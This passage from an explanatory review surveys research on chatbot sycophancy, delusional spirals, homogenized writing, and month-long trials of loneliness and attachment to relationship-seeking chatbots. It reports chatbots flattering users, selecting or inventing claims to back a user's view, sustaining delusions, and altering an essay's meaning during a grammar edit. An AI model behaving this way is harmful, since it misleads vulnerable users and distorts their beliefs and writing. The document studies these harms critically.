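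Some evidence suggests that chatbots' style is spreading beyond the text they produce. Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, looked for these words in unscripted speech, where people are unlikely to be reading out a chatbot's text. They compared 22 million words from episodes of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, from before and after 2022. Twenty words that chatbots favor became roughly 23% more common on a weighted average. Synonyms of those words rose by about 3%, which could be due to chance.

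Six of the 20 words became less common, including "crucial" and "realm". "Align" became 37% more common, but podcasters may have used it more because AI alignment had become a popular subject. Many of the speakers probably use chatbots themselves, so any effect might be direct rather than a spillover. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether chatbots caused the change.

News writing is a similar case. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that writing on several online platforms became more uniform in complexity after ChatGPT's release. News articles changed in the same way but to a lesser degree, and for them the level of AI adoption did not predict the change. The paper suggests that journalists may be picking up the style from what they read. That would be a spillover, but the same result could appear if something unrelated to AI were making news writing more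 uniform.

### How empty agreement adds up

Several research groups have built mathematical models of how small influences could accumulate into large ones. The simplest case needs only Bayes' rule, which says how a rational person should revise a belief:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false. Suppose the man who suspects there is a code in car licence plates starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that he is right. He tells a chatbot, which agrees. He assumes that a chatbot is 1.5 times as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, so he multiplies his odds by 1.5. But this chatbot agrees with everything, so the correct ratio is 1 and he should not have changed his odds.

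| Agreements so far | Odds that the code is real | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 58 to 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 15 | 438 to 1,000 | 30% |
| 20 | 3,325 to 1,000 | 77% |

After 20 agreements, the odds are about 3.3 to 1 in favor of the code. Someone checking any single reply might find nothing alarming in it. Li and colleagues call the habit of judging a system by its separate outputs and overlooking harms that depend on the whole history "trajectory neglect".

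The result is very sensitive to the likelihood ratio. If the man had used 1.1 instead of 1.5, the same 20 agreements would have raised his probability only to 0.7%. He also treated 20 agreements from one source as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller version and simulated it. Their user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

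1. The user voices one of the two opinions, at random, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports what she just said, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
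4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

For this user, each claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, the same as in the licence-plate example. If she starts at even odds, hearing 12 more claims for the falsehood than for the truth makes her more than 99% certain of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues count it as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes that certain within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy.

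Spirals are rare with an impartial chatbot (below 1% of conversations, according to a random-walk calculation from these settings). They become more frequent as π rises, and the increase is detectable even at π = 0.1. At π = 1 the rate is 50%, because the chatbot only echoes the user, who is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. A chatbot that made random claims regardless of what the user said produced fewer spirals than the sycophantic one, so within the model, agreement causes harm beyond the harm from false information.

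Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything reduced the number of spirals but did not end them. In their settings, a piece of evidence picked at random has a 40% chance of supporting a false opinion, but with two pieces to choose from, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. So while the user is voicing the false opinion, a sycophantic chatbot that never lies can still back her up more often than not.

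The other remedy was to warn the user. An informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its claims, but has to work out from its replies how often it does so. She spiraled much less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery became so obvious that she stopped trusting the chatbot. With both remedies in place, the risk still rose with π. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selected truths show fewer signs of bias than made-up claims do.

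The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title needs a qualification, because the spiral rates approaching 50% all belong to the unwarned user, who reasons perfectly but is wrong about what kind of chatbot she is talking to. By a general property of Bayesian updating, a warned user can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The danger in this model therefore depends heavily on how much users discount flattery. It also matters that the simulated user has no friends, newspapers or experience to consult, and that she starts out 50% confident in the falsehood, when few people would give even odds to there being a code in licence plates. Chandra and colleagues report that a lower starting belief in the falsehood makes spirals rarer but leaves the pattern the same.

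Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a chatbot that supplies examples chosen to fit whatever hypothesis the user proposes. The user treats these examples as a fair sample of the world. If 30 out of 100 users start with the right hypothesis, on average 30 hold it afterwards, but users are typically more confident, including those who are wrong. This happens in the model even when users have no bias toward their own ideas.

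Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "all even numbers", but most people think of something narrower, such as "increases by 2". People who got further examples from an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot found the rule 5.9% of the time, and their confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. People who got random even numbers found it 29.5% of the time, and their confidence fell by 57 points. The chatbot's examples were clearly less useful than random ones. But no group worked alone, and earlier research on this puzzle found that people left to themselves also mostly test examples that fit their own guess. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the chatbot left anyone worse off than working without it.

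In a third model, from *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), a chatbot's agreement has no lasting effect on a user's belief until it crosses a threshold. The strength of the feedback, *a*, is the chatbot's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's appetite for flattery, and *r* is the strength of the user's natural pull toward each of two opposing views. If *a* is less than 2*r*, the user returns to being undecided. Above that threshold, the undecided state becomes unstable and the user settles on one of the two views, which only strong outside evidence can then change.

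This matters for measurement because the two models predict different relationships between dose and response. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, every increase in sycophancy adds some risk for an unwarned user. In the model by Ghosh and colleagues, making a chatbot slightly more flattering could push the few users who were close to their threshold past it and leave most others unchanged, which would barely affect the average. Ghosh and colleagues used no data from real users, so their paper can't show which relationship is right.

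### Chatbots and users that feed each other's beliefs

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader account, in which the user and the chatbot both change. The name comes from a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The team includes psychiatrists and AI researchers; most members are at Oxford or University College London, two treat patients in UK clinics, and three work at Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind.

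Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop that starts with training. Companies tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so chatbots learn to validate what users say. Chatbots also adapt to everything said so far in a conversation. When a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot's reply builds on it, the user reads that as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider, and the user's next message is more suspicious. The researchers expect people with psychosis to be at particular risk, because people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Isolated people may talk to the chatbot more and have fewer people around them who might disagree.

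To illustrate this, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations about a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch. More paranoia in either side's message predicted more in the other's next message. But GPT-4o-mini played both the worker and the chatbot, and the researchers had told it to play characters with various degrees of paranoia. The simulation is therefore evidence of how that model continues a conversation, not of how people react. The researchers acknowledge this limit and call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

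Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a feedback model to real conversations. They collected 390,447 messages from 19 people, most of them reached through a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. They then used a language model to label the messages that endorsed a delusion. The statistical model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user than when it included only the user's influence on the chatbot.

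A delusional message from a user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. If that is right, making chatbots less sycophantic would not be enough, because a chatbot that had once endorsed a delusion might keep doing so to stay consistent with its earlier replies.

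These estimates describe which messages tend to follow which, but they don't establish cause. Someone in the middle of a manic episode might write increasingly strange messages whatever the chatbot replied. Mehta and colleagues say it would be unethical to deliberately draw people into long delusional conversations, so they could not test causation with an experiment. The 19 people were a highly selected group, so we can't estimate from their logs how often such loops occur among ordinary users.

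### How variety could shrink, or survive

The models of homogenization concern a whole population of writers. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, represent each writer's style by how often the writer uses various features of language. With each use of a chatbot, the writer's style moves a little toward a target that mixes the style the writer prefers with the chatbot's. In the long run,

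style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × chatbot's style

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the pressure to conform. How fast writers adapt affects only how soon they get there.

Suppose Ana naturally starts 60% of her contrasting sentences with "however", Ben starts 10% of his that way, and the chatbot does so 40% of the time. With λ = 0.5, Ana ends up at 50% and Ben at 25%, so the gap between them halves. The other rows in the table apply the paper's formulas to two more arrangements. In one, the company keeps retraining a shared chatbot on what Ana and Ben write. In the other, each has a personal chatbot that learns from feedback made up of two-thirds its own user's writing and one-third the average of both users' writing.

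| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| One fixed chatbot | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| One chatbot, retrained on both writers | 47.5% | 22.5% | 25 |
| Personal chatbots | 53.75% | 16.25% | 37.5 |

Retraining a chatbot on the writers' own output changes the style they converge toward, but it doesn't bring them closer together if both writers feel the same pressure to conform. Personal chatbots preserve more of the difference between writers. Variety disappears completely only if everyone has the same target, for instance because everyone fully adopts a shared chatbot's style (λ = 1). If writers keep some attachment to their own different styles, variety usually settles at a lower level.

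Thejaswi and colleagues also ask why writers would conform. Polished, standard prose may please reviewers, but each writer who adopts it makes everyone else a little less distinctive by comparison. Writers ignore this harm to others, so they conform more than is good for the group. If, in the model's units, the reward for conforming is 3, the value of standing out is 2 and the penalty for giving up one's own style is 1, each writer moves halfway to the chatbot's style, although the group would be best off if nobody moved. Writers who never use a chatbot are also worse off, which makes this a formal case of a spillover. The same convergence would be harmless standardization if nobody cared about standing out.

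The model is about style, so it is not direct evidence of whether people's ideas converge. Thejaswi and colleagues warn that their simulations use illustrative settings and do not estimate real convergence.

Personalization preserves variety in this model, but Li and colleagues list memory among the features that could strengthen the feedback loop between a chatbot and its user. Giving a chatbot a better memory might therefore slow homogenization but worsen delusional spirals. Researchers who measured only one of these effects would misjudge the change.

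### From a possible cause to an actual one

A formal model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues showed that a chatbot that never lies can still lead a rational person into a delusion, which one could reasonably have doubted before. But a model can't show whether the mechanism operates in real users, or how strongly, because that depends on quantities the modelers chose. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio people attach to a chatbot's agreement, and raising it from 1.1 to 1.5 in the simulations raised the result from 0.7% to 77%.

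Experiments can narrow this down. In one of the largest, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then either talked to a chatbot or did not. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Their choices should have moved further apart if they had taken its advice at face value. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% expected the gap to widen.

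Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, allow for it, and still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot narrowed the gap less, but did not significantly widen it compared with no chat. The licence-plate calculation leaves out any such benefit because the chatbot's agreement there contains no information.

This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary sycophancy generally pushes people to extremes in decisions like these, but much weaker evidence about delusional spirals. Each participant made a series of short, unrelated decisions and had no chance to return to the same idea night after night. People who used AI less often also converged less, possibly because they had less practice discounting flattery. A sample of 1,500 could also easily miss a very small minority who do not discount it at all.

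## Experiments on single conversations: agreement, opinions and writing

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) concluded that sycophancy is common and harmful, a gloomier view than Conlon and Schwardmann's. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, is the best-known experimental work on sycophancy and the *Science* paper whose comparisons Tappin criticized. Their claim that chatbots affirm people's actions 49% more often than humans do comes from a test of chatbots' replies, and their claim of harm from three experiments with 2,405 people.

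### Where the 49% comes from

Cheng and colleagues sent three sets of messages to 11 language models. For most of the messages, GPT-4o judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do, or did neither. The endorsement rate is the number of endorsements divided by the total number of endorsements and disapprovals. For the Reddit quarrels, the models had to say whether the poster was in the wrong.

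| Messages | Humans endorsed | Models endorsed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit quarrels in which the community blamed the poster | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts | no human figure | 47% |

The 49% figure appears to be the average of 48 (the gap on advice), 51 and 47. If so, it is a difference in percentage points, although "49% more often" sounds like a relative increase. On requests for advice, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did.

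The human rate for the Reddit quarrels is zero because the researchers picked only posts where the community had sided against the poster. Any disagreement with the community therefore counts as sycophancy, and a chatbot that answered at random would have been rated sycophantic 50% of the time. Including posts where the community sided with the poster would help separate flattery from error, because a flattering chatbot would get nearly all of those right, while one answering at random would get only half right.

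The gap on advice also depends on which replies are counted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the numbers for each model in a preprint with the same title. The endorsement rate excludes replies that neither explicitly endorsed nor disapproved, which were most of the replies from both humans and models. With those replies included, the models endorsed the user in about 25% of cases and the humans in 12%. The models were still twice as likely to endorse, but the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13, and two of the 11 models were no more likely to endorse than humans. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models that companies have since replaced.

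### Quarrels, real and imagined

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels taken from Reddit. In one quarrel, a man tells relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, and the news reaches his sister-in-law, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Reddit users had blamed the poster in all four cases, while GPT-4o had defended the poster. Participants read either a reply that defended them or one that agreed with the Reddit users.

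In the other experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers recruited people who remembered a quarrel very similar to one of four mild examples, such as a partner getting upset about a visit to an ex's art show. They told one version of the chatbot to regard the user's behavior as justified and the other to regard it as wrong, and told both to be polite and empathic.

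Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize, make things better or change their behavior. The table shows the flattered group's average rating minus the criticized group's.

| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
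| Imagined quarrel, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the real quarrels, the flattered group's average rating for being in the right was 25% higher, and its average rating for willingness to make amends was 10% lower. The effects may be smaller here because people already have opinions about their own quarrels.

In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person. In their messages, 50% of the flattered participants apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the criticized ones. Writing an apology is closer to real behavior than answering a survey question, although nobody received these messages.

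Making the replies warmer or labeling their author as human or AI did not significantly change the effect on people's judgments, so telling users that a machine wrote the reply is unlikely to protect them. Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and rated their likelihood of returning to the chatbot 13% higher. They also didn't seem to notice the flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that 7% of flattered participants and 8% of criticized ones called the AI objective or unbiased in written comments.

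### The missing neutral chatbot

Tappin's objection to the experiments, that the alternative chatbot condemned the user, is easy to write down. Let S be the average rating of being in the right after the flattering chatbot, C the average after the critical one, and N what the average would have been with no chatbot at all. Then

S − C = (S − N) + (N − C).

In the live experiment, people's ratings were 1.04 points higher after flattery (S) than after criticism (C). If ratings with neither (N) would have been halfway between the two, flattery raised ratings by 0.52 points. If N would have equaled S, flattery had no effect and criticism lowered ratings by the full 1.04 points. The data can't separate these cases because participants gave their ratings only after the chat.

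Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version of the chatbot. They explain that one is harder to build than it sounds because people often took neutral replies as mild approval.

In a letter to *Science*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University pointed out that people flatter each other too. The researchers' reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, argued that it was reasonable to compare chatbots with outsiders, such as Reddit users and advice columnists, because many users expect a chatbot to be a neutral outside voice. It added that judgments from paid online workers had given similar results. It left open whether friends and family would side with the user more or less than strangers do.

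*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Two of its researchers also worked on the *Science* paper. Among 1,099 people, talking once with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking once with the neutral one. This fits the suspicion that criticism produced much of the gap in the *Science* study. It doesn't settle the matter, because blaming the other person is not the same as thinking yourself in the right or refusing to apologize.

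In another experiment, flattery did have some effect compared with the neutral chatbot. The 592 participants discussed a personal problem with either the flattering or the neutral version, then thought about raising it with a partner, friend or relative. The flattered group expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

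The *Science* experiments still show that a company can change how willing people are to make amends by changing whether its chatbot sides with them. The flattering version was also realistic. When the researchers gave the same conversations to the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed users at rates much closer to the flattering version's than to the critical version's. The results are therefore good evidence of what would happen if a company replaced a typical 2025 chatbot with a critical one.

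### Do users want more flattery?

Cheng and colleagues warn that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it. That preference also depends on the alternative. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people chat briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, then choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

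Little evidence suggests that people want more flattery than chatbots already give them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated a chatbot with an "objective" persona at 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. They did not rate an ordinary chatbot significantly differently from the sycophantic versions. When Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more sycophantic than usual, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward more sycophancy over time.

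These tasks differ a lot, and someone who dislikes flattery about an investment may welcome it about a divorce. Still, the results suggest that competition might keep sycophancy near its present level.

### Three kinds of sameness

The claim that chatbots are making everyone alike can mean that different models give similar answers, that people who write with chatbots produce similar texts, or that people's own beliefs are converging. Evidence for one of these is often presented as evidence for another. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that chatbots could narrow the perspectives people hold, but much of the evidence they cite about perspectives concerns what models generate. That evidence can't by itself show that people's beliefs are converging, because a writer can ignore a chatbot's suggestion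 or accept it without changing her beliefs.

All three claims need a measure of variety. A common one starts by having a model convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b** is

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

where **a** · **b** means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |**a**| is the square root of **a** · **a**. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The average over all pairs of texts is the mean pairwise similarity, and a higher value means less variety.

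Suppose three university applicants write essays, one about a grandmother, one about a chess club and one about a farm. Each essay's embedding has four numbers, which measure how much the essay is about the grandmother, the chess club, the farm and resilience, in that order. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, without such clear meanings.) A chatbot advises each applicant to add a lesson about resilience, and a teacher grades the essays out of 10.

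| Applicant | First draft | Grade | With the chatbot's advice | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 7 |
| Tom | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 5 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 7 |
| Priya | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 7 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 8 |

Any two first drafts have a similarity of 0, and any two revised essays have a similarity of 1 ÷ (√2 × √2) = 0.5. Every essay has improved, and the mean pairwise similarity has risen by 0.5.

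The loss of variety across a whole population depends on how many people take the advice, because only pairs in which both writers took it become more alike. If a share *p* of a large group of such applicants takes the advice, the mean similarity is about 0.5 × *p*². That is 0.02 when 20% of them take it and 0.32 when 80% do, so quadrupling the share increases the loss sixteenfold. A homogenizing effect could therefore be hard to see early on and grow quickly as more people adopt chatbots.

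Two essays on the same question can have similar embeddings even if they reach opposite conclusions, so some researchers count distinct arguments instead.

### What the models write

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model essays on public controversies. The study took 1,039 short essays by human contributors to 195 *New York Times* debates and put the same questions to five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax). An argument counted as unique if no other essay in the same group made substantially the same one. Of the main arguments in the human essays, 65.3% were unique, compared with 3.4% of those in the models' essays. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without the pursuit of sterility, but only two of the nine human writers did.

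Asking the models for a varied set of essays greatly increased the share of unique arguments, to between 45% and 82% depending on the model. Even so, a typical model made only about half of the arguments the human writers had made, and tended to miss the more unusual ones.

The comparison probably overstates the difference. The *Times* had invited its contributors to a debate, and editors who organize debates want people who disagree. Nine people asked about cleanliness but not chosen for a debate might well repeat one another more. The researchers also reduced each model's repeated answers to one representative argument before comparing the models, which removed any variety within a model. No human used a chatbot in this study, so it is evidence about what the models offer writers but not about what writers do with it.

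### What people write with a chatbot

Early experiments had already looked beyond model outputs to effects on people. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with an opinionated language model affected users' own views. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser reported that generative AI made individuals' work more creative but the work as a whole less diverse, as in the essay example.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to have access to GPT-4o-mini and 45 to write without it. They found that heavy use of the chatbot raised the proportion of essays that took no side by 68.9%.

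The 55 participants with access chose how much to use the chatbot, so that result is not randomized. The researchers classed 28 of them as light users, including 12 who refused to let the chatbot write any of their essay, and compared the other 27 with the control group. People without a firm opinion about money may be more likely to write a neutral essay and more willing to let a chatbot write it. Comparing all 55 with all 45 people in the control group would avoid this problem, although the light users would dilute any effect.

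The heavy users' essays also formed a tight cluster when the researchers plotted their embeddings, while the light users' essays were about as spread out as the control group's. This could mean that asking a chatbot for facts or criticism preserves the variety that is lost when it writes the text. This comparison has the same weakness, since light and heavy users chose their own groups.

The second part of the study has a better comparison, between a student's revision and a chatbot's revision of the same essay. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students made small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when told to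 make only minimal edits. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronoun use by 40–60%, while the students' use of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

Some edits changed the meaning. One student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. A model instructed to correct the grammar nearly reversed this claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

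This is strong evidence of what the models do to a draft if nobody intervenes. A real student could have rejected the edits, and might well have noticed that one, so the result is closer to an upper limit on the changes that end up in people's finished work.

### After the session ends

Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologize right after the chat, and nobody knows whether the participants who had real quarrels went on to apologize. The researchers then told all participants that the chatbot's stance had been part of the experiment. This was the decent thing to do, but after it, a follow-up a month later would not have shown how long the effect lasts without a correction.

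Random assignment also gives a chatbot to people who would not have asked for one. People who choose to take a quarrel to a chatbot may have nobody else to ask, or may already be sure they are right, and flattery might affect them differently. To check for this kind of difference, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before each decision how much they wanted the chatbot's advice. They found no evidence that participants wanted advice most for the decisions where it did least to bring opposing sides together. Researchers studying quarrels could also record who wants to consult a chatbot before assigning anyone to one.

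Self-selection is a bigger problem without random assignment. Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for a leading machine-learning conference, 21% of which a detector had classed as AI-generated. Those reviews scored papers one point higher on average than the others did. The chatbots may have raised the scores, or the reviewers who used them may have been less critical to begin with.

Beliefs are harder to study than texts, and convergence is not always bad. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot brought opposing choices closer together, but it also made answers 0.12 SD more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. Some participants presumably became more alike because they learned the same facts.

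There are signs that the chatbot changed the essays on money more than it changed the writers' thinking. Heavy users were as satisfied with their essays as the control group was, but rated them as less creative and much less in their own voice. Researchers could test whether their thinking had changed too by having both groups write about a new question a week later, without a chatbot, and comparing the mean pairwise similarity of the essays within each group.

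## Trials lasting weeks: loneliness, dependence and political views

Most of the experiments on sycophancy and writing lasted a single session, while many people have used chatbots for years. Some effects may take weeks to appear, and others may fade once the novelty wears off. A few research groups have run trials long enough to look for both.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known of these trials, which lasted four weeks and had 981 participants. Seven of the 11 researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the chatbot in the trial.

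The researchers randomly assigned participants to type to the chatbot, talk to a version with a neutral voice, or talk to one with a more engaging voice. They also randomized whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it.

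Neither the type of conversation nor the use of text or voice had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Those who trusted it more, or found it more socially attractive, tended to be more dependent on it.

Every participant in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues had a chatbot, so the trial can compare versions of a chatbot but can't show whether having one makes people lonelier. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, list it among the trials without a control group. The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper, from March 2025, put more emphasis on participants being less lonely, on average, after the four weeks. That might have happened anyway, since loneliness also fell in the group without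 a chatbot in the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

Press coverage focused on the heavy users. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* reported that "higher chatbot usage translates to higher loneliness", which sounds like cause and effect. The MIT Media Lab had advised against generalizing the results.

### Why heavy use in a trial is still only a correlation

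The researchers randomized only the version of the chatbot, and participants decided how much to use it. So although this result comes from a randomized trial and resembles the dose-response curves that toxicologists use as evidence that a substance is poisonous, the randomization does not show that the amount of use had an effect.

For example, suppose 400 people start a trial with a loneliness score of 50 out of 100. Half get a text chatbot and half get a voice chatbot, and neither affects anyone's loneliness. During the month, 100 of the 400 go through a breakup or lose a close friend, and their scores rise to 70. They now have more free evenings, so 80 of them become heavy users, compared with 120 of the other 300.

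| | Final loneliness | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had an ordinary month | 50 | 120 | 180 |
| People who had a bad month | 70 | 80 | 20 |
| Average final loneliness | | 58 | 52 |

Heavy users end up six points lonelier than light users, even though the chatbot had no effect. Random assignment still made the text and voice groups comparable. Each contains about 50 people who had a bad month, so both average about 55, and comparing them correctly shows no effect. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so random assignment doesn't make heavy and light users comparable.

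Statistical adjustment may not fix this. The MIT and OpenAI analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps if lonelier people already used the chatbot more on day one. In the invented trial, everyone starts at 50, so there is no starting difference to adjust for. Comparing changes in loneliness gives the same gap, because heavy users' scores rise by eight points and light users' by two.

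The correlation can even point in the wrong direction. If heavy use reduced loneliness by three points, heavy users would average 55, still three points above light users. A company that limited use because of that gap would make people lonelier. The gap would also be six points if nobody had a bad month and heavy use raised loneliness by six points, so the correlation alone isn't enough to determine the effect of heavy use.

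The trial by Zhao and colleagues, which blocked people's access to chatbots for two weeks, indirectly tests whether time spent with chatbots causes loneliness. If it does, the heaviest users should benefit most from stopping. But the reduction in loneliness was unrelated to how much time participants said they had been spending with AI each day. It was larger among people who had started using ChatGPT earlier. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people are poor judges of their own screen time and the trial excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day. A trial that randomly assigned people to different amounts of use would be a much better test.

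### Randomizing how friendly a chatbot is

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomized how friendly the chatbot was rather than how much time people spent with it. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, or the University of Oxford. They studied "relationship-seeking" chatbots, which joke, confide in the user and talk as if they had feelings.

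A language model represents a conversation internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained a list of their own, **v**, that makes a model more relationship-seeking when added to its activations:

new activations = old activations + λ × **v**

At λ = 1 the model is very warm, at λ = 0 it behaves as usual, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers could change λ in small steps. Users could not easily talk the model out of its manner, which they can sometimes do when a chatbot is only following written instructions.

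They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ and had them talk to the model, Llama-3.1-70B, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0). The first four rows use scales of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points |
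| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (± 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (± 0.06) |

The warm versions lost most of their extra appeal within a month, but people who used them were still sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship. Using the warm versions did not make them healthier. A single-session experiment would have found only the initial appeal. This is a reason for caution about the evidence that users prefer sycophantic chatbots, because much of it comes from brief chats.

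The researchers assigned λ at random, so differences in outcomes between its values are causal effects, unlike the differences between heavy and light users. Attachment was highest at a moderate λ of about 0.5 and lower at 1, where the chatbot was perhaps too friendly to be believable. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at λ = 0.28. If this pattern holds for other models, making such a chatbot somewhat friendlier would increase attachment.

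The researchers also looked for people who seemed to want the chatbot more while liking it less, meaning that they became sadder at the end of conversations while rating the chatbot as less likeable and engaging. About 23% of participants fitted this description. To compare groups, Kirk and colleagues used the number needed to harm, which is how many people must receive an exposure for one extra person to be affected:

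number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with the exposure − share affected without it)

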